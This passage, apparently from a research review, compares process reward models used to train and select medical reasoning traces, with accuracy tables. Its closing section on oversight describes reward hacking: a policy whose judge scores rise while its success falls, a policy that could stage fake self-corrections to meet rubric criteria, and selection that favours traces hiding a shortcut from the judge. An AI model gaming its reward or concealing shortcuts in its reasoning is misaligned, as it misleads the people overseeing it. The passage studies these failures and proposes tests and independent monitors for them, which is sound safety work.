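Each term measures how far a score is above or below the average of its comparison group, in standard deviations. If two of the eight traces are right, the outcome term is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the others. A step one standard deviation better than similar steps gains only 0.05. But if all eight traces are right or all are wrong, the outcome term is zero and the process term supplies the whole signal. This may explain why such a small weight made a large difference to average accuracy:

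| Training, all with a search tool | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answers and one process score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answers and step rewards | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Giving the whole trace a single process score barely helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit, since a badly argued conclusion can give a good first search a low score.

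The larger FaithMed model scored 74.8% on MedQA, and Process Reward Agents scored 81.9%. The two started from different models and used different prompts, so the gap may not come from the methods alone. But under the compute assumptions above, a FaithMed answer with 5,000 tokens of input and output would need less than 1% of the computation used by Process Reward Agents.

### Using one judge for training and selection

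Yun and colleagues tried to build Med-PRM's preferences into a policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B write several traces for each training question, ranked them by their lowest step reward and fine-tuned the model on the top-ranked ones. They left out questions that the model always answered correctly. Then they used Med-PRM again to select among 64 traces from the fine-tuned policy:

| Method on MedQA | Original policy | Fine-tuned policy |
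|---|---|---|
| One trace, average of 64 | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority vote | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Best-of-64 | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Reward-weighted vote | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Yun and colleagues present the final 79.2% as a 10.4-point improvement over the original model. Selection alone accounts for 9.5 of those points, and fine-tuning adds 0.9, or about 12 questions. On single answers, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the original model, and its average over all seven benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.9%. Training therefore did not teach the policy to do well without the judge selecting its answers. One possible reason is that Med-PRM had documents when it chose the traces, while the policy learned to imitate the traces without seeing those documents.

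A policy that writes worse answers on average can still do better when a judge picks the best of several. Suppose one policy always writes answers worth 0.6, and another writes answers worth 0.9 a third of the time and 0.3 otherwise. The second policy averages 0.5 on single answers, but if a perfect judge picks the best of four, the average rises to 0.78.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to suit the procedure that will later select among its answers. It converts each answer's reward into the share of the original model's answers which that answer beats, reshapes this number to suit the selection procedure, and trains the policy on the result. For best-of-N, this improved the rate at which the selected answers beat those of the original model, also chosen by best-of-N. The researchers used a different version against attackers who sample repeatedly until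 they get a harmful answer, where the policy's worst answer matters most. Across the two uses, the gains over other training methods were 3 to 8%. The developer must know the selection procedure in advance, and changing it might require training again.

### Oversight of the reasoning

A separate judge is easier to check than a preference built into a policy's weights. A developer can test the judge on labelled steps, store its scores for later review and replace it if it proves unreliable. A frozen policy also can't learn to raise the judge's scores, because the rewards don't change its weights.

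Fine-tuning removes this protection. In one of Choudhury's longer training runs, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the judge's reward kept rising. Pan and colleagues explain that training moves a policy towards text unlike the examples its reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Choudhury trained several judges on different parts of the data to see whether their disagreement would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too.

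FaithMed rewards the written reasoning, so its policy could also learn to score well without reasoning better. One criterion is a visible self-correction, in which the model names a tempting diagnosis, gives the finding that counts against it and switches to another. The policy could learn to do this routinely, starting with a wrong diagnosis it was never likely to choose. The trained models met more of the criteria, but those criteria also determined their rewards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

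Selecting among a frozen policy's traces can make its reasoning look sounder than it is. For example, 80% of the traces might solve the problem properly, 18% might openly use a shortcut, such as a hint that gives away the answer, and 2% might use a shortcut without mentioning it. If a judge rejected every trace with an open shortcut, the remaining traces would show no visible shortcuts, but the share with unmentioned ones would rise from 2% to 2.4%. If those traces looked especially convincing and the judge scored them highest, best-of-16 would select one for 28% of questions.

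Sohn and colleagues' experiments can't show whether online selection has this effect, because they measure only final answers. To test it directly, researchers could add a hint about the correct option to some exam questions, then check whether the policy used the hint by removing it and seeing if the answer changes. They could then compare how often the policy uses the hint without mentioning it when the search draws 1, 4, 16 or 64 candidates per step.

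Fine-tuning a policy on traces selected by a judge, as Yun and colleagues did, trains the judge's errors into the weights. The policy may then make mistakes that the same judge can't detect. To monitor it, a developer needs a second judge or human reviewers whose scores aren't used for selection or training.
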